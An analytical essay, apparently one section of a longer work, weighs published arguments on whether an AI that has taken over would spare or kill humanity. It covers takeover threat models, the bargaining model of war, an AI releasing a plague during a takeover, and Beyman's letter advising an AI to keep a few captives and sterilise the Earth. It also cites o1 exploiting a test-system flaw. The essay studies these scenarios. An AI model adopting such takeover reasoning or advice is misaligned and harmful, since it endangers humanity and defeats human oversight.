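S(t) + H(t) + D(t) − R(t) − M(t) > 0, at every time t

S is what the AI gains by satisfying whoever may be simulating its world, H is the value of any other use it has for people, and D is the value of keeping its side of acausal deals. R is what it would gain by permanently removing the danger people pose, and M is the value of their atoms and habitat. Turchin leaves out kindness because he is writing to an AI that has none. Readers who expect an AI to have some kindness can add it to the left-hand side.

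The inequality has to hold at every moment because the AI needs to kill people only once. It looks easy to satisfy late in the AI's growth, when M is Turchin's 1 in 100 billion or less and R shrinks too. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* explains that once an AI has a strong enough advantage, guarding against people takes only a fraction of the resources the AI has set aside for them. Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side in the exchange with Soares, argued that even several superintelligent AI police for every person would not take many resources compared with keeping that person's body running.

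Turchin's own numbers weaken his case while the AI is young. He writes that being switched off would then be a billion times worse for it than going without people's atoms. Bostrom (2003), writing about humanity's expansion into space, gives a way to compare danger with delay. He calculates that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. At that rate, a month's delay is about as bad as a 1 in 12 billion risk of losing everything. If leaving people alive gave them even a one-in-a-million chance of defeating the AI, that risk would be about 12,000 times as bad for the AI as the month's delay. A motive to spare people that is worth a billionth of the AI's resources would be too small to make up the difference.

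But killing people is also dangerous for a weak AI, so R may be negative. Suppose people have a 10 per cent chance of shutting the AI down if it leaves them alone. If releasing a plague would cut that to 5 per cent, the AI has a strong reason to release it. If the attempt would alarm the survivors and raise the chance to 15 per cent, the AI is safer leaving people alone, even if it doesn't care about them. Turchin argues for the second case. He says mass killing would stiffen resistance, whereas an AI could make itself indestructible without killing anyone. Until then, it could trade with people, for example by selling them treatments for ageing.

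Greenblatt makes a similar argument from human coups, which are often surprisingly bloodless because bloodshed doesn't help the plotters. He thinks an AI might do best by building power gradually. In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader replied that plotters usually need people to rule over and an AI would not. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and a lethal virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. The reasons to spare people are therefore probably most likely to be outweighed in the middle period, when the AI can already kill nearly everyone but is not yet strong enough to ignore them.

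John Clark Levin, who answered Greenblatt in 2026, thinks people would fight desperately during that period if they saw that the oceans were going to boil. The AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. To avoid both outcomes, it would have to disarm people without killing them before it began its industrial expansion, which may take more resources than exterminating them. A motive strong enough to make it do so would probably also be strong enough to stop it from killing billions by accident. Levin therefore expects either relatively few deaths or almost complete extinction.

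Turchin never shows that the inequality holds at all times. He says it is safe to assume that people are worth 1 per cent of all the resources available to an AI, which would outweigh all but a serious danger, but he gives no calculation. He also argues that S is largest when the AI is young, because simulators would be most likely to test young AIs, so this part of his case depends on the simulation argument. Greenblatt claims only that a very small motive could prevent deaths from industrial expansion, and he thinks it probably would not do much to reduce killing during the takeover itself. The estimates of the resources needed to spare people apply to an AI that has already won, so they support the argument only after the takeover.

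### Many chances of a kind preference

The main motive Christiano proposes for an AI that had won to spare people is slight kindness, a willingness to devote a tiny share of its resources to what weaker beings want. He estimates that humanity as a whole would devote well over a millionth of its resources to this. MIRI's position seems to him to require near certainty that AIs would devote less than a trillionth. He finds that confidence strange because humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, are a million times kinder.

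Christiano's argument depends on his expectation that an AI's preferences, like a human's, will be numerous and only loosely related. The more separate preferences a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind. Suppose an AI has a million independent preferences of equal weight, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being kind. The formula for alternative routes gives a 63 per cent chance that at least one is. That preference would receive a millionth of the AI's resources, a thousand times what is needed if sparing people takes a billionth of them. Christiano adds that training would put little pressure on the AI to lose this preference, because one so small hardly affects how well the AI performs.

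If training shaped all million preferences together, so that either all or none were kind, the chance would drop from 63 per cent to one in a million. Christiano acknowledges that the chances multiply only to the extent that the preferences are uncorrelated.

The example also assumes that each preference controls a share of the budget. Another reader of the Redwood Research notes objected that preferences need not work that way. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of their fruit money on apples. An AI that cared about people in this way would consider how much it gave up in absolute terms, and slightly more than one galaxy becomes permanently unreachable every year. However small a fraction of the total that is, if sparing the Earth meant a year's delay, the AI would have to prefer the Earth to a whole galaxy of a hundred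 billion stars.

Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, not slight caring. By caring he means that the AI would still give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources after learning how much it had. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would not do this. But he says that people often have other kinds of concern, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The argument that an AI would spare people because doing so takes few resources therefore depends on the AI having a motive that grows with its wealth. A mind whose parts bargained over its resources might have such a motive, but one that ranked every possible use of a galaxy and chose the best would not. Estimates of the resources needed to spare people don't show which kind of mind people will build.

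Even an AI that gave away shares of its wealth might have too many causes to support. Yudkowsky points out in the MIRI essay that if Arnault gave $77 to things at random, he would run out of money before he reached three billion of them, and there are far more possible things than that. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, one commenter replied that people would not be asking for a random gift. If you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and turned it into an empire, you might ask him to keep paying you the $77 so that you didn't starve. The commenter expected that the real Arnault would agree, and another reader noted that he has given around $100 million to charity. This comparison is better than a random gift because humanity already exists and the AI has to decide what to do with it, whereas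 the AI may never consider most of the billions of other possible causes. The comparison still relies on Arnault having ordinary human sympathies.

An AI with a small motive to spare people may also never get round to acting on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue tiny aims that are unrelated to the rest of their work, even when those aims need few resources, because arranging them is more trouble than it's worth. He thinks an AI in the middle of a vast industrial expansion might do better, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely. Levin doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses so carefully. He argues that when today's AIs defy people, it is usually because they have lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona, and that an AI in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed itself.

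Christiano's many chances also count for little if a kind preference is so improbable that a million chances are too few. Yudkowsky thinks it is that improbable, and has listed the accidents that made humans kind. People needed to trade favours but weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship. Their neighbours tended to be their allies. They understood others by imagining themselves in the same position, and they came to believe in religions and in objective morality. Evolution also did little to reshape them once they were clever enough to calculate their interests directly. Yudkowsky expects an AI to turn out differently because it would have a different history.

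Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from the same list. If ten or so separate causes each make people somewhat kinder, human kindness did not depend on one freak event. Other minds would have their own mix of causes, some pushing towards kindness and some away from it, and a sum of many small contributions varies less, relative to its size, than a total that depends on a single factor. He accepts that the list picks out causes that happened to matter for humans, but thinks it would be easy to name ten others for AIs.

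The odds that a mind will be kind depend on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten causes, and a mind has an independent 50% chance of having each. If kindness needs all ten, 1 mind in 1,024 will be kind, whereas all but 1 in 1,024 will be kind if any one cause is enough. Christiano is probably right that the items on Yudkowsky's list look like separate contributions, since someone who had never heard of objective morality could still feel sorry for a neighbour. But they may not be independent. Trading favours, making allies and imagining oneself in another's position are all habits of creatures that live among rough equals and need one another's help, and a mind that had never lived that way might lack all of them.

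## The view that the reasons fail together

Soares and Yudkowsky think that nearly every reason for hope has the same weakness as the argument from kindness. Each depends on the AI wanting people as they are, and they think hardly any AI that companies might build would want that. They first work out what an AI with no interest in people would do with the Earth, then argue that most kinds of interest in people would not change the result much.

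### An AI with no interest in people

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) considers an AI that is "truly indifferent" to people and all other sentient creatures but has some goal that more energy and matter would help it reach.

Living things are a source of energy. Soares recalls, from a calculation he hasn't redone in years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could use that energy to think faster or launch its probes sooner, and so reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

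People often reply that the Sun and the asteroids hold far more energy than the Earth's forests. Soares answers that an indifferent AI will take the biosphere too, as long as harvesting it yields more energy than it uses. Using the Sun would also be fatal to people, because the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere) or pulled it apart.

People are also a danger to the AI, even if they are no match for it themselves, because they have built one superintelligence and could build another that rivals it. Soares expects the AI to find it easier to take people apart than to monitor them forever while they try to evade the monitoring.

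Finally, an AI might spare some people because they are useful, as humans keep cows. Soares replies that humans keep cows partly because they can't yet turn the same matter into something they want more, and that the number of horses fell sharply once there were cars. Most of the remaining horses exist because some people like horses. A capable enough AI would stop trading with a person once it could turn that person's atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone that needed no payment.

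Soares calls the result overdetermined, meaning that any of several causes would be enough to produce it. An AI with no fear of rivals would still take the sunlight, and one that left the Sun alone might still kill people to protect itself. The formula for combining alternative routes to survival also applies to these causes of death. If three of them each had an independent 80 per cent chance of operating, people would escape all three less than 1 per cent of the time.

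But these causes are not independent, because they all assume the AI is indifferent. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for people could leave them some sunlight, guard against rivals and keep them alive even if they were useless to it. The causes of death would then fail together, just as the reasons for hope do if the AI is indifferent. Lengthening Soares's list would therefore tell us very little about an AI that cared slightly.

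Some of the causes are also weaker than others. One reader of Soares's post pointed out that a superintelligence would be much better than people at building the next one, so it should worry more about its own successors than about rivals that people build. Another thought it could destroy human technology, since people without it wouldn't build a rival any time soon, though most of them would probably die without their supply chains. Shulman argued that a secure AI would need very few resources to guard against people, and Christiano thought pollution from rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill people than a Dyson sphere.

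None of these objections would matter if an AI wouldn't give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare humanity. Christiano accepts that such an AI is possible, but thinks people are more likely to die because AIs fight each other, because a weak AI kills them during its takeover, or because an AI has some preference that conflicts with their survival.

### Something better than people

Many of the hopeful reasons identify something that an AI might want and that people provide. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that people are almost never the best way to get it. Suppose the AI wants as much as possible of some quantity X, and could put the matter and energy that keep a person alive to any use that physics allows. It keeps the person only if:

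X from the person ≥ X from the best other use of the same resources

As the AI becomes more capable, it finds more and better alternatives, so the right-hand side grows while the left-hand side hardly changes. A person who is useful to the AI early on may therefore stop being useful as it improves.

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the two men imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are roughly symmetrical and people manufacture many wheels, so a hopeful person could argue that the AI would want to keep people. But it could rearrange a person's atoms into something more symmetrical, or build a factory that made symmetrical objects faster than people do.

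Suppose instead that the AI's idea of symmetry is so peculiar that it ranks human bodies above everything else. It would still have no reason to leave the people now alive in peace. It could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies with as few resources as possible. Farmers similarly had no better source of eggs than hens, so they bred hens that laid faster and kept them in miserable conditions. People who object to those conditions care about the hens, which is different from wanting eggs.

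Soares and Yudkowsky chose symmetry as their example because truth and beauty sound so nice that readers stop checking the argument. The AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber expected an AI that loved simple explanations to love people, since people are good at finding them. The AI company xAI hopes that an AI devoted to truth and curiosity would keep people for much the same reason. In both cases, the AI could build something that did the job better than people. Soares and Yudkowsky write in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that even if a superintelligence benefited from a variety of opinions, it could design AI minds that differed from one another far more than people do.

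An AI might also want something that resembles people. Soares wrote a parable about this in 2023, which he and Yudkowsky reprint in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*. In it, an engineer is reassured by the thought that an AI's values won't be simple. The AI then burns everyone for fuel and fills galaxies with puppet shows, in which vaguely human-shaped figures act out drives the AI picked up in training. The puppets' speeches are all different, and nobody is there to watch them. The AI's values were complex, as the engineer expected, but something other than people satisfied them best.

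If this is right, the reasons based on use and many of those based on ethics all depend on the AI wanting actual people and not a substitute. Thinking of another way people might be useful doesn't make that more likely, so a longer list adds hardly any protection.

The replacement argument doesn't apply to every reason, though. If aliens would trade for living humans, or the makers of a simulation want to see how the AI treats them, the preference that matters is someone else's, so the AI can't substitute puppets unless it can fool them. Soares also rejects most hopes of this kind, but for different reasons, which involve decision theory and how many aliens would care.

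Another exception came from a reader who suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI wouldn't bother to create people, but it would leave existing people alone. The inequality doesn't apply here because there is no X to increase, and killing people to replace them with better ones would break the AI's rule against killing. To dismiss this reason, Soares and Yudkowsky need to show that training is unlikely to produce such a rule, or that the rule wouldn't last.

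### Caring in the right way

Soares holds that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks the hard part is giving the AI the right thing to care about, which is no easier if the AI will spend a billionth of its resources on that thing than if it will spend all of them. He refers readers to two older ideas, the orthogonality thesis and the fragility of value. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a cleverer AI won't necessarily be kinder. The fragility of value is the claim that a superintelligence aiming at even slightly the wrong thing would probably lose most of what people value.

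In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, he and Yudkowsky grant for the sake of argument that an AI picks up "free people getting what they want" as one preference among millions. They then list ways this could go wrong, as illustrations rather than predictions. The AI might grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction. It might satisfy people's spite as readily as their love, hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s, or steer their development towards its own strange tastes. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which outnumber all other animals. Or it might digitise everybody's brain and leave the copies alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the system would become dictator until the stars died.

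They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve people might similarly want to change them first. This is an objection to Christiano's picture of many loosely related preferences, in which a small share of resources goes to satisfying a kind preference without interference from the others.

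Several of the outcomes on their list would leave people alive. A humanity stuck with the values of the 2020s, or one that an AI was slowly changing to suit its own tastes, could still be a lasting population descended from people living today. Soares and Yudkowsky may well be right that very few of the ways an AI could care slightly about people lead to a wonderful future, but many more would be enough for survival.

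Greenblatt made a related objection in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), an essay defending the title of the book. He imagined people discovering intelligent aliens who asked to be left alone, and whose lives contained more suffering than people would like. Soares answered that people would surely check whether the aliens kept slaves or tortured animals. Greenblatt doubted that people would then do anything the aliens considered as bad as killing them all. His example shows that a distorted preference can still protect those it concerns, but it relies on human kindness, which Soares doesn't expect an AI to have.

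### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky wrote *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* against an argument common among "effective accelerationists", who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They say superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius r at a distance d, so the share of sunlight it receives is:

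πr² ÷ 4πd² = (r ÷ 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and is 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares that share to $77 of Arnault's fortune. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere for the Earth would lose that share of its energy.

Yudkowsky means the comparison with Arnault to refute only the step from "the AI has plenty" to "the AI will spare some". Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and whether he would depends almost entirely on that condition. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the Solar System wouldn't even need to be large. So he answers people who rely on size alone, but leaves open what an AI with a slight wish to spare people would do.

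One argument is that people could pay for their sunlight by trading with AI. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, while Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia gets the same food for 25 hours of work and Sylvania for 45.

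The calculation assumes that Sylvania continues to exist and leaves out whether Freedonia would gain more by seizing Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work wasn't always worth the price of their hay, and many were sent to glue factories. Likewise, to buy the sunlight they need, people would have to turn it into something worth more to a superintelligence than anything it could make from the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

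He also has to explain why an AI would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. He says companies train AIs to persist with hard problems because persistent AIs are more profitable. During a hacking exercise, OpenAI's o1 found that the program it was supposed to break into had failed to start. It found a flaw in the test system and used it to start the program and make it print the answer. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider that a failure and build another.

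The o1 incident is good evidence that an AI may persist with a task it has been given, but weak evidence that it would want the output of an entire star. Yudkowsky's argument for the latter is more technical. He claims that if training gives an AI a hundred uncontrolled goals, at least one will probably be a goal it can always achieve a little better with a little more energy. Christiano argues in the same way that at least one of a million preferences will probably be kind. Both claims could be true of the same AI, which would then want nearly all the sunlight but might leave some for the Earth.

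Yudkowsky complains that his critics keep changing the subject. When he refutes the argument from the Solar System's size, they say that AIs will love people like parents, and if he had refuted that, they would have brought up size. He wants people to judge each step separately before they add up the arguments. That is a fair demand to make of anyone who treats size as enough by itself. But the claims that sparing humanity would take few resources and that AIs will care slightly about people are like Swinburne's two premises about Smith's hair, because neither proves anything without the other. Showing that each fails alone therefore doesn't show that they fail together.

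### Eight purple whales

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, another page of the supplement, Soares and Yudkowsky imagine a reader who has heard many hopeful and many frightening stories about AI, and so settles on a middling probability of catastrophe. They ask this reader to consider a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales in the world, all of them purple. Imaginative writers could fill one book with hundreds of stories that end this way and another with stories that don't, but nobody should conclude that the prediction has a middling chance of coming true. The outcome is so specific that it won't happen unless the main forces steering the world are directed at it, and they say much the same of a good outcome from superintelligence.

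Soares and Yudkowsky are right that the number of stories means little. Three hundred stories, each with a chance of 1 in 10 million, have a combined chance of at most 3 in 100,000. They also think that people usually invent the hopeful stories by starting with an outcome they like and looking for a motive that would lead an AI to it, without trying to imagine the many other things the AI might do. Turchin's list came from this kind of search.

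Human survival may not be as narrow an outcome as eight purple whales. It may be closer to "there are still some whales", a much broader prediction that can come true without anybody aiming at it, provided that nobody ruins the sea. The comparison with purple whales is a good one if an AI's industry would make the Earth uninhabitable, because people would then survive only if the AI deliberately protected them. But if the AI already has some rule or preference against killing people, survival is no longer a strange coincidence, and the comparison can't show how likely such a preference is. The authors tell readers to look at the arguments, and the one that matters here is about whether an AI would care about people.

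### What counts as dying

In Soares's 2023 argument, death is certain only if the AI is fully indifferent to humans. When readers kept raising other cases, he added a clarification to the start of the post and acknowledged, "with some exasperation", that the argument needs a further step to show that AIs are unlikely to care at all. He stated the same condition on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that people tend to die as a side effect if AIs "don't care about you at all" and use the world's resources for their own ends.

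In his reply to Christiano he conceded much more. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expected it to build an optimised copy of humanity, which he counts as killing the original. He found it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens. He also said he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in an alien zoo, on an asteroid converted into a computer, or even around a star of its own. He hadn't thought much about which of these was most likely, because they all seemed to him to matter little compared with the loss of the rest of the universe.

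One reader objected that an alien zoo is much the same as an AI taking everything else and leaving people alone, which the post had seemed to rule out. Shulman went further, arguing that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He added that Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that everyone would almost certainly die, which misleads them if it isn't true. Shulman compared this to climate activists claiming that missing an emissions target would soon kill all of humanity.

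Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He said that in every plausible future he could see, people's bodies burn, and whatever survives is closer to an afterlife. He observed that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would be confined to the Solar System with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely.

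The argument resumed when the book came out. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Soares and Yudkowsky explain that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty. They compare it to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, when a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him. They still call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at around 25 per cent. In the discussion of Raemon's essay, he told Soares that the book's title was literally wrong. Soares replied that he counts more outcomes as death than Greenblatt does, including people being altered as much as wolves were to make dogs, and backups of people being sold to aliens. He wanted his critics to say so plainly if they were hoping for backups to be sold.

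Greenblatt answered that the definition made little difference. He was happy to count unwanted uploading and horrifying alterations as death. He still expected some people to be alive in the ordinary sense in most worlds where AIs take over, because keeping their bodies alive would also take a secure AI very few resources.

Soares is right that stored minds don't amount to sparing humanity, but Shulman's objection to the slogan is sound. The argument from indifference supports the claim that an AI that doesn't care at all will kill everyone. To conclude that "everyone dies", Soares and Yudkowsky must also show that an AI is very unlikely to care enough, or to answer to somebody who does. Neither the sunlight nor the whales provide evidence of that.

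## The view that reasons to kill offset reasons to spare

Someone can reject Soares's picture of a wholly indifferent AI and still put little trust in Turchin's list, because tiny motives to kill people could be as decisive as tiny motives to spare them.

Suppose an AI's reasons to spare people are together worth 30 billionths of its resources, and keeping people alive takes one billionth. Those reasons far outweigh the resources needed, so if nothing else matters, the AI spares them. But if it also has reasons to kill them worth 35 billionths, it kills them, and someone who had listed only the reasons to spare them would have predicted wrongly. On this view, a long list of small reasons to spare people doesn't show that the AI will spare them until someone has listed the reasons to kill them just as carefully.

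### Beyman's answers to the 2023 letter

Alex Beyman attempted such a list in a reply to Miller and his co-authors. He too writes to a future AI, but advises it to secure its own freedom and safety before it considers any bargain with people. He hopes it will show mercy, but thinks people have no right to demand it, given how they treat animals. He goes through the letter's reasons one by one, rejecting some and accepting others only as grounds for keeping a few people.

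| Reason in the 2023 letter | Beyman's answer | Whom it would save |
|---|---|---|
| People may prove useful later | Conserving sloths takes a few thousand of them, not a billion | A few thousand people |
| The AI may misunderstand its own goals | A good reason not to kill everyone | Some people, but not billions |
| If the AI isn't conscious, its preferences should count for much less than people's | Captives could do any work that needs consciousness, and for some research their brains would do | A few captives, or only brains |
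| Keeping people alive takes few resources | True of a small captive group, but a free population would keep growing | A small captive group |
| Respecting property keeps markets working | People can't sell an AI anything it couldn't make better itself | Nobody |
| The world may be a simulation | Nobody can disprove this, and an AI that gives in to it never becomes free | Nobody |
| Aliens may disapprove | Most aliens are probably machines, and the AI could find allies among them | Nobody |
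| There may be a universal morality | Human morality favours humans, so a machine's may favour machines | Nobody |

A few thousand people are less than a millionth of everyone now alive, and keeping them captive would not count as sparing humanity.

Beyman's point about numbers also changes how motives add up, because the same few thousand captives could serve every purpose he accepts in the first four rows of the table. Once the AI had them, one more person would be worth almost nothing to it for any of these purposes. Together, the purposes would therefore give it no reason to sacrifice even a trillionth of its resources for the other eight billion people.

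His answer about consciousness misses the letter's point, which is about whose preferences matter more. Some of his outright rejections are also unconvincing. He dismisses the simulation argument partly because the people who make it are trying to manipulate the AI, but their motives have no bearing on whether the AI is in a simulation. He adds that giving in guarantees captivity, while taking the risk offers at least a chance of freedom. That might persuade an AI that valued freedom above everything, but a paperclip maximizer would want freedom only for the sake of paperclips, so it would compare how many it expected to make under each option.

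### The opposing list

The main reason Beyman gives for an AI to kill people is that they are dangerous. He thinks they would never stop scheming to overturn an AI's rule, if necessary by building other AIs. Even simple robots need dozens of elements, and people could disrupt the supply of any of them, whereas people on a habitable planet need only clean water, shelter and food. He therefore advises the AI to keep its few thousand humans in a space habitat, where it controls the air, and to sterilise the Earth once it has taken whatever is valuable there.

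He also argues that a free population would need more and more resources. If humanity grew by 1 per cent a year and each person needed Turchin's 10 tons of habitat, the habitats would weigh as much as the Earth after about 2,500 years. But this is a reason to limit births, which an AI could do without killing anybody. Beyman replies that people would find the limits humiliating, but that matters to the AI only if they can still do something about it.

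Christiano defends the argument that an AI would need few resources to spare humanity, but in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* he also gave many of the reasons an AI might kill people. People might die in a war between AIs. An AI might be too weak to win safely without killing people. It might threaten them to make them back down, then carry out the threat. An AI's preferences might also conflict with human survival if it wanted the Earth in particular as a giant data centre, was unwilling to delay its expansion into space, or simply didn't like humans very much.

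The risk of war has to be included in the calculation separately from dislike, because a small motive to spare people can outweigh a small dislike but not the prospect of losing a war. Ten independent routes to survival at 5 per cent each gave a 40 per cent chance of survival. If there is also a 30 per cent chance of a war that kills everyone regardless of how the AIs feel about people, the chance of survival falls to 28 per cent, and adding more routes cannot raise it above 70 per cent.

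An AI's small preferences can conflict with human survival without being hostile. One reader of the Redwood Research notes pointed out that an AI might have a slight wish to improve the Earth by some measure, such as economic growth, beauty or obedience to the law, and that the improvements might kill everyone. The reader asked why, if small motives matter, only the ones people would like should count. Greenblatt answered that keeping people alive would take an AI very few resources, even if it destroyed the Earth. An AI that wanted a data centre and also cared slightly about people could build the data centre and move the people into a shelter. Its motives concerning the planet therefore don't always offset its motives concerning people.

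A wish to see people dead, or altered beyond recognition, can't be accommodated in this way. Redwood Research thinks an AI might pick up such a wish because people feature so heavily in its training, but considers this unlikely. Its reason is that an AI that reflected on its values would probably settle on something less specific than a wish about the humans now alive. Reflection might equally remove a specific fondness for them. But a motive to spare people can also be general, such as respect for what existing beings want, and it is hard to think of an equally general principle that would favour killing them. This gives some reason to expect that the reasons to kill and the reasons to spare don't fully offset each other.

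### Why a weak AI might fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so even enemies usually do better by striking a deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses this idea, known as the bargaining model of war, to study conflict between humanity and AIs of roughly equal power. Suppose the AIs would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would cost each side a share c of the resources in dispute. The AIs prefer peace if they get more than p − c, and people prefer peace if they give up less than p + c. Both sides therefore gain from any deal in which:

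p − c < the AIs' share < p + c

The two sides may fail to find such a deal if they disagree about p. Goldstein expects them to disagree, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought a war like this before. If c is 10 per cent, and the AIs put their chance of winning at 70 per cent while people put it at 40, the AIs will want at least 60 per cent and people will offer at most 50.

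People and AIs may also be unable to trust each other. If the AIs are growing stronger, they will be able to demand better terms next year, whatever they promise now. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can, and AIs that foresee the attack have a reason to strike first.

Goldstein's last cause of war bears most directly on how many people would die. Enemies often limit a war by sparing something both sides have, such as civilians or cities. AIs may have neither, so even if both sides wanted to avoid total war, they might not find a limit that each could expect the other to keep.

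The model doesn't apply to AIs vastly stronger than people, which would lose very little in a conflict, as Goldstein notes. It explains why killing might start before a takeover is complete, at a time when small reasons to spare people would have the least influence.

### Observers who punish mercy

Many of the reasons in both letters have the form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to believe in God. A traditional reply is that another god might punish believers. The same reply works against imagined observers of an AI. One simulator might reward the AI for mercy, but another might be testing whether it sticks to its task, and might switch it off for wasting effort on people. Beyman similarly reverses the simulation argument, suggesting that humans may be the ones on trial, in a simulation that an AI runs to see whether they enslave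 their own machines.

Suppose an AI gives probability p to an observer who would destroy it for killing people and q to one who would destroy it for sparing them. The net advantage of mercy, as a share of everything the AI has, is:

p − q − the cost of sparing people

If p is one in a million and the cost is one billionth, the cost affects the decision only when q is within about 0.1 per cent of p. Otherwise, the decision depends on which observer is more likely. An AI with no evidence about this would have to treat the two as equally likely, so they would cancel out. But slight evidence either way would be enough to change the decision.

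Redwood Research finds it unclear why anyone would want a powerless group of humans killed, except perhaps as a threat, but thinks some powerful beings somewhere probably care about things like human survival. This is some evidence that observers who would punish an AI for sparing humanity are rarer than observers who would reward it.

In the discussion of the Redwood Research notes, one reader wrote that "Pascal's Wager has to account for multiple gods wanting multiple things". Some aliens might pay for a living humanity with its own star, but others might prefer a stored, unaltered copy of humanity to a population that had changed over millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt replied that it would be rather surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people about as bad as killing them.

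### Whether killing can wait

Turchin foresaw the symmetry objection. He replies that some of his probabilities aren't tiny, and that killing people is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares them can still kill them later. Even if the imagined observers cancelled out, the AI would therefore have a reason to wait until it knew more. He adds that sparing people only means doing nothing, whereas Pascal's wager requires an action. That isn't true of an AI whose industry is about to boil the oceans, since it would have to stop and build shelters to spare people.

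Waiting is also a poor policy for an AI that may not survive the wait, because its own destruction would be as irreversible as humanity's. Turchin guesses that people are worth 1 per cent of all the resources an AI could have. If so, the AI should accept a total risk of up to about 1 per cent of losing everything in order to spare them. It would reach that limit in ten months if leaving them alone carried a risk of 0.1 per cent a month, and in just over eight years if the risk were 0.01 per cent a month.

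The answer therefore depends on how long the danger lasts, and Turchin argues that it would be short. A young AI would need people to produce its electricity and much else, so killing them would kill it too. By the time it could do without them, it might be a cloud of microscopic machines somewhere in the ocean that even nuclear weapons couldn't destroy. There would then be little or no time when it could survive without people but they could still destroy it. This argument assumes a sudden jump to very advanced technology. If the AI depended on mines and factories instead, the vulnerable supply chains Beyman describes could keep it in danger for years. The argument also doesn't cover danger from rival AIs. Turchin accepts that his message won't work on two AIs fighting for control of the world, unless they follow its advice to cooperate.

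Killing may not be irreversible either. Turchin advises an AI that must kill everyone to freeze or scan their brains first, so that it can bring them back. An AI that took this advice could kill everyone and still have the option of reviving them. His reply to the symmetry objection is therefore a good argument for preserving information about people, but a much weaker one for leaving them alive.

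### Resistance, collapse and irrationality

Levin expects people to fight back when an AI's industry threatens the oceans, which would give the AI a reason to kill them that it didn't have at first. He expects their resistance either to hold or to fail completely. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories greatly reduce deaths, but if the hospitals overflow and the factories close, deaths can suddenly rise more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but if the army loses, the massacres begin. Levin also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, roughly half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill about half the passengers. This all-or-nothing pattern is partly why he puts the expected death toll from a takeover as high as 89 per cent.

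The airliner is a weak comparison because its passengers are all in the same crash. People live on every continent, and past plagues have often killed a large part of a population without killing everyone. Levin has a better argument, based on the growth of destructive power. For most of history nobody could destroy a city centre in an instant, but a few decades after Hiroshima humans could do it tens of thousands of times. An AI that was quickly gaining power might likewise spend very little time able to kill half of humanity but no more. However, this argument is only about the AI's abilities, which it might not use in full, just as people have so far not used most of their nuclear weapons.

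Levin doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses carefully. If it doesn't, it might never compare the reasons to spare people with the reasons to kill them, which would undermine both lists. One reply is that an AI that erratic would be bad at taking over the world, and Redwood Research similarly notes that developers select strongly for capability. But an AI could become erratic later. Levin imagines one that runs a high-energy physics experiment, gets a result that overturns its understanding of the world, and turns to killing everyone even at great risk to itself.

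An irrational AI might also be irrationally kind. But random behaviour by something so powerful would probably be bad for people, because they can survive in a much narrower range of conditions than machines can. Levin observes, for example, that electronics could survive in many more climates than humans could.

### Survival in bad conditions

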